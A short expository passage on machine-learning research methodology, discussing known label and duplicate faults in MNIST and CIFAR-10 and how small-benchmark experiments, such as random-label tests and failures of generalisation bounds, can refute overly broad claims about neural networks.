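Few datasets have had their faults studied as closely as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Anyone using CIFAR-10 can look up which test images have duplicates and which labels reviewers rejected, then check whether excluding those images changes the result. Newer and larger datasets may have just as many faults that nobody has counted.

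A small benchmark can also refute a general claim. One clear failure on MNIST is enough to show that a claim that some bound explains generalisation in neural networks is too broad. Nagarajan and Kolter found such a failure in bounds that grew with the training set while the error fell. Experiments with random labels on CIFAR-10 likewise showed that explanations based on network size were too broad. Success on MNIST is weaker evidence, because many different theories succeed there.

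For an experiment to refute a claim, the claim must cover networks of the kind tested and the experiment must be sound. Guess and Check seemed to refute the idea that gradient descent matters, until Peleg and Hein found that its SGD networks had stalled at the start of training.
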